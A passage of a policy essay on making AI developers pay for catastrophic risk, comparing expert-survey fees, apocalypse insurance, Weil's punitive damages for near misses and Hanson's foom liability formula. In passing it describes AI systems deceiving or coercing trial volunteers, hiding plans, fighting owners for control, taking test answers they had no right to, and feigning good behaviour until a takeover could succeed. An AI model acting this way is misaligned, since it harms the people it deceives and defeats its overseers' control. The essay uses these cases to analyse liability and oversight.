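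Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The developer then gains nothing by playing down its own risk, but it can still exaggerate a rival's risk to raise that rival's fee. Trout counts this as an advantage, because it tempts developers to break any agreement to give low answers. He would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. But developers would still have a reason to lie. Leaving them out of the survey would solve this, but it would also lose the private knowledge that made a survey attractive.

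Independent experts may have a stake too. Trout wants the fees to pay for safety research, and many people who study AI risk could apply for that money. Others want AI development to slow down or speed up, and might slant their answers toward that goal. Lehmann notes that these scoring methods assume respondents don't care how their answers are used. When they do care, as political advisers usually do, a different method is needed.

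Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods and concluded that none could yet be recommended for use in policy. Most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum told participants that honesty would pay, without explaining the scoring. That promise made people more honest, but a developer facing a $5bn fee would hire someone to study the formula. In a test of a related method, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and they were less truthful than a group on flat pay.

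The rule also can't correct honest mistakes. Even with truth scoring, 43% of participants in Weaver and Prelec's second experiment said they recognised *Sister Act 3*, a film that doesn't exist, probably because they had heard of the first two. Experts who shared a false belief about AI could all answer honestly and still be wrong. The rule is probably worth using to get careful answers from independent experts, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it to make developers honest.

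### What the fee does to the example developer

Suppose the example developer does one large training run a year and pays the full expected loss. Its $2bn precaution halves the risk, so the correct fee falls from $5bn to $2.5bn. Because the government has taken over its liability, the developer no longer saves anything in expected damages, and the lower fee has to justify the whole cost. The precaution pays only if

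recognised share of the improvement × $2.5bn > $2bn,

so the assessors have to recognise more than 80% of it. In other words, their estimate has to fall from 1% to below 0.6%. If the developer stayed liable and paid the fee as well, 70% would be enough.

| Estimated chance without the precaution | Estimated chance with it | Saving on the fee | Worth $2bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | $2.5bn | Yes |
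| 1% | 0.7% | $1.5bn | No |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | $1.25bn | No |
| 2% | 1% | $5bn | Yes |

Experts may find it easier to judge how much a precaution helps than how large the risk is. They might agree, for example, that better security would block half the ways of stealing a model. But if they estimated the original risk at 0.5%, the developer would skip the precaution, even though the experts had judged its effect correctly. If they estimated the risk at 2%, the developer would take the precaution but then pay $5bn a year, twice the harm it was still imposing, and might give up worthwhile work.

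Trout criticises the indemnity fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely. His own scheme could repeat the mistake. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question has experts estimate how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of it. Their answer would be the same whether or not the developer took precautions. He also mentions individualised fees, but experts would then have to study each company's safeguards, which would reduce the survey's cost advantage over inspections.

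### Paying the people at risk

Supporters of "apocalypse insurance" want developers to pay everyone whose life they endanger, and to pay before any disaster happens. This is closer to a purchase than to ordinary insurance, because the developer pays people for permission to put them at risk. An ordinary insurer could charge almost nothing for cover against human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

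If the example developer's $5bn went to all 8 billion people, each would receive about 63 cents a year, or 31 cents if the developer took the precaution and the assessors recognised its full effect. The developer pays the same amount as under Trout's fee, so its incentive is the same.

The scheme differs from a purchase because nobody could refuse. Some people would not accept the risk for any sum, and if each of them had a veto, no developer could operate. A government would have to set the price for everyone, which makes the scheme a tax paid out to the public as a dividend. Developers might offer a share of their future profits instead of cash. A promise of 10% of profits would cost the developer nothing if the world ended, and unless the percentage rose with the risk, it would give the developer no reason to be careful.

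Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an AI tax can redistribute gains and losses or pay for regulators as well as discourage harm. Apocalypse insurance would redistribute. Trout would put the money into safety research through quadratic financing, in which developers choose projects and the government adds to their contributions:

project's total = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)².

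A project gets $4m if one developer gives it $4m, but $16m if four developers give $1m each, because the government adds the other $12m. The formula favours research that many developers would use but none would fund alone. One company would also be tempted to pose as four, so the government would have to check who was contributing. Research seems a better use of the money where the harm is unrecoverable, since 63 cents would not protect anyone.

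### The price of extinction

Suppose a developer's work has a 0.1% chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. American regulators value a life at about $10m when they weigh up safety rules, according to AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an episode of a podcast about AI risk. Even at only $1m, the expected loss is

0.1% × 8 billion × $1m = $8tn a year.

The $8tn fee is about 60 times the cash that Anthropic had when it filed to sell shares. No developer could pay it, so it amounts to a ban. Halving the risk would cut the fee to $4tn, which no developer could pay either. A developer that could afford $5bn a year would have to reduce the risk to about one in 1.6 million.

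The ban may be right. A 0.1% annual chance of killing everyone means an average of 8 million deaths a year, and no government would license a factory that killed that many people. The sum is also low, because it is based on a tenth of the usual value per life and leaves out people who would have been born later.

On the other reading, the sum counts the harm and ignores the benefits. About 60 million people die every year. If AI led to medicine that prevented more than about 13% of those deaths, it would save more than 8 million lives a year. The developer would earn only part of what that was worth. Charging it for all the harm, with no credit for the benefits its customers don't pay for, could block work that would save more lives than it took.

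That objection is reasonable, but it assumes the benefits have to come from this developer now. If the same medicine could arrive two years later at a tenth of the risk, the ban would only delay the benefit by two years. The average also counts extinction as 8 billion separate deaths, when it would also end everything people might have gone on to do. The fee formula can't determine how much that loss matters or whether a delay would lower the risk. A legislature that adopted the formula would be making those judgments when it chose the numbers.

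### Disputed probabilities

Experts also disagree about the probability of extinction, and the fee depends on how their estimates are combined. Suppose 95 of 100 experts say a developer has no chance of causing extinction and five say the chance is 0.1% a year. The average estimate is 0.005% a year, which makes the fee $400bn, but the median is zero, so there would be no fee. Both are ordinary ways to combine survey answers, and the choice between them determines whether the developer has to close.

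Weil, who prefers liability to a tax, told AXRP that a carbon tax works because officials can measure carbon dioxide and every tonne does the same damage, whereas two AI models of the same size may pose very different risks. He would rather wait until a system has done some harm, when courts can learn more about how dangerous it was. He answers the complaint that nobody knows the probabilities by arguing that detailed safety rules need even more knowledge, because regulators must know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is.

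He also expects that, if insurance is compulsory, insurers will judge the danger more cautiously than a developer that dismisses it. That should work for large accidents that leave insurers in business. Insurance alone does nothing to prevent extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay for it. An insurer would have a reason to care about that risk only if the law also charged developers for lesser incidents that pointed to the same danger.

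### Weil's damages for near misses

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an accident that kills a million people, for which no developer could pay the damages. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such accidents in cases where the harm was small enough to compensate. They would pay punitive damages, which go beyond the harm that the person suing has suffered.

In his main example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. The developer presumably believed the system was safe, but could not have been sure that any failure would be so limited. If a reasonable developer would have seen a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the damages would include a millionth of the value of everyone's lives, which is $8bn at $1m a life.

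Weil's formula for the punitive damages owed to each victim is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate. C_P is the victim's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also help prevent the catastrophe, compared with the average for all compensable injuries.

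Suppose the example developer has a near miss in 20% of years, each costing victims $20m, and the precaution halves that rate. The expected compensable harm is then $4m a year. If N is the developer's whole expected loss of $5bn and the last fraction is 1, the victims together receive

$5bn × ($20m / $4m) = $25bn.

| Yearly figures | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near miss | 20% | 10% |
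| Damages for each near miss | $25bn | $25bn |
| Expected damages | $5bn | $2.5bn |

The precaution saves the developer $2.5bn a year, exactly as much as it would under a perfectly assessed fee, and the developer can pay the $25bn out of its $50bn. But a jury could easily divide by the wrong figure. If it used the $20m that the victims actually lost instead of the $4m loss expected in advance, which the formula requires, it would award only $5bn, or $2.5bn if the developer had taken the precaution. Expected punitive damages would then be $1bn a year without the precaution and $0.25bn with it, so the precaution would save only $0.75bn a year and the developer would skip it.

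### Whether courts could do this

American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. An award of $25bn for $20m of harm would be 1,250 times the harm. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to make such a change themselves. A state legislature could drop the need for recklessness, and a clear statute might also satisfy the constitutional concern about fair warning. Weil was still promoting the plan in February 2026, alongside strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the notice for a talk at Harvard College (2026).

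Trout doubts that the plan would work even if it were legal. He expects juries' estimates to vary widely, and thinks developers might get more for their money from good lawyers than from safety work. Weil answers that juries don't have to be accurate in each case, because a developer will take the right amount of care if it expects the awards to be right on average.

The average award is less reassuring when the developer can't pay the largest ones. Suppose a near miss brings a 90% chance of a $5bn award and a 10% chance of a $205bn award. The average is still $25bn, but the developer can lose no more than $50bn, so it expects to pay only $9.5bn. The precaution would save it $0.95bn a year, which is too little to justify the cost. A fixed schedule of damages would avoid this problem.

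### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson had already suggested such a schedule. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control and it kills everyone. Hanson, in *Foom Liability*, reasons that for every complete disaster of this kind there should be many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. He would hold owners strictly liable for harm in such cases, require them to carry insurance, and set damages at

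D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M and F. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- The system was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owner monitored it negligently.
- Its values had changed greatly.
- It fought its owner for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

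Suppose M is $10m, F is 3 and the victims lose $1m. If none of the conditions apply, the owner pays $11m. If all eight apply, it pays about $72bn, which is more than the example developer owns.

In the case of the break-in at Hugging Face, one condition could triple the damages. OpenAI's system acted as an agent, could do many tasks and took test answers that didn't belong to it. If the harm was $1m, those three conditions would bring the damages to $297m. If a court also found that OpenAI's delay in noticing the break-in was negligent monitoring, the damages would be $891m.

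Hanson worries less than many people about an imminent AI disaster, and wanted a policy that would be useful if the danger was high and cheap if it was low. Under his formula, developers pay nothing if near misses never happen, whatever experts had feared, while an advance fee would charge them anyway. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, because it gives all eight conditions equal weight and some of them are matters of degree. He would rather have courts estimate the actual danger, even roughly. Hanson's version seems more practical for juries, because they would never have to put a probability on extinction, although lawmakers would need some view of that probability to choose M and F.

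A reply, also titled *Foom Liability*, describes at first seeing the plan as close to a total ban on human-level AI, but on reflection preferring it to any likely pause. It suggests that the most ambitious developers worldwide should carry insurance for $10bn to $100bn of damage.

### Catastrophes without near misses

Both plans depend on small failures happening before the large one. But a capable system that intended to take control might behave perfectly until it was sure it would succeed. Weil replies that some systems would try too early, or would care so much about a narrow goal that they didn't mind getting caught. He adds that the threat could work even if no near misses happened, as long as developers expected them. However, he told AXRP that catastrophes without warning would need other policies.

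In the example, if near misses happened in only 2% of years, damages for each one would have to be $250bn to provide the same incentive, and the developer couldn't pay that. Even if every near miss cost the developer all of its $50bn, near misses would have to happen in at least 7% of years for the precaution to be worthwhile, counting the $0.25bn the developer also saves in ordinary liability. An advance fee doesn't require near misses to be that common, because the developer owes it even in years when nothing happens.

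### Hidden near misses

Damages of $25bn would also give a developer a strong reason to hide a near miss. If only half of near misses were discovered, the damages would have to double to $50bn to have the same effect. If only a third were, the damages would have to triple, which is more than the developer could pay. A fee creates a similar temptation, because if news of a near miss doubled the experts' estimate from 1% to 2%, the developer's next fee would rise by $5bn.

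One way to encourage reporting is to charge developers more for near misses that they hide. Suppose a developer with $50bn pays $25bn for a near miss that it reports, but loses everything if investigators find one that it hid. It will report as long as the chance of discovery is above 50%. Rewards for whistleblowers, protected logs and inspectors inside the company could raise that chance. Outsiders could also expose some incidents. The victims of a fraudulent drug trial would notice that they were ill, but an AI's escape attempt that staff stopped inside a laboratory might have no outside witness.

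A developer could also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a filter costing $0.5bn a year halved the number of near misses but left the yearly chance of the $500bn disaster at 1%. With fixed damages of $25bn, the filter would save the developer as much in damages as the $2bn precaution, at a quarter of the price. The last fraction in Weil's formula addresses this problem by reducing the damages for accidents that have little connection with the catastrophe. To use it, a jury would have to work out which safety measures prevent both the accidents and the catastrophe, a question AI researchers have not settled.

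### Developers in other countries

A national charge may also move dangerous work abroad, which Faivre and Cen list as a pitfall of taxing AI. In the example, the precaution's net benefit to society is $0.5bn a year, which equals the expected loss from a 0.1% chance of losing $500bn. The world would be worse off if the charge shifted enough work to less careful foreign developers to raise their yearly risk by more than 0.1 percentage points.

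A government could reduce the shift of AI development abroad by charging every developer that sells AI services in its market, wherever it trains its models. If the United States did this, a foreign company would gain little by staying away from American regulators unless it also gave up American customers. The charge would not apply to foreign developers that sold only in their own countries, or to people who downloaded a model's published weights. Spending the fees on safety research would help a little, because foreign developers could also use the published results.

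Weil thinks liability would be much easier to enforce around the world than a ban on advanced models. But when the fee for a risk of extinction runs to trillions of dollars, it is effectively a ban, and a developer in a country without the fee could still kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to warn of that outcome, told Hanson that foom liability might help if it applied worldwide. Governments that wanted a common fee would first have to agree on the probability behind it. They would have less to agree on under Hanson's formula, which requires only two numbers and a list of conditions.
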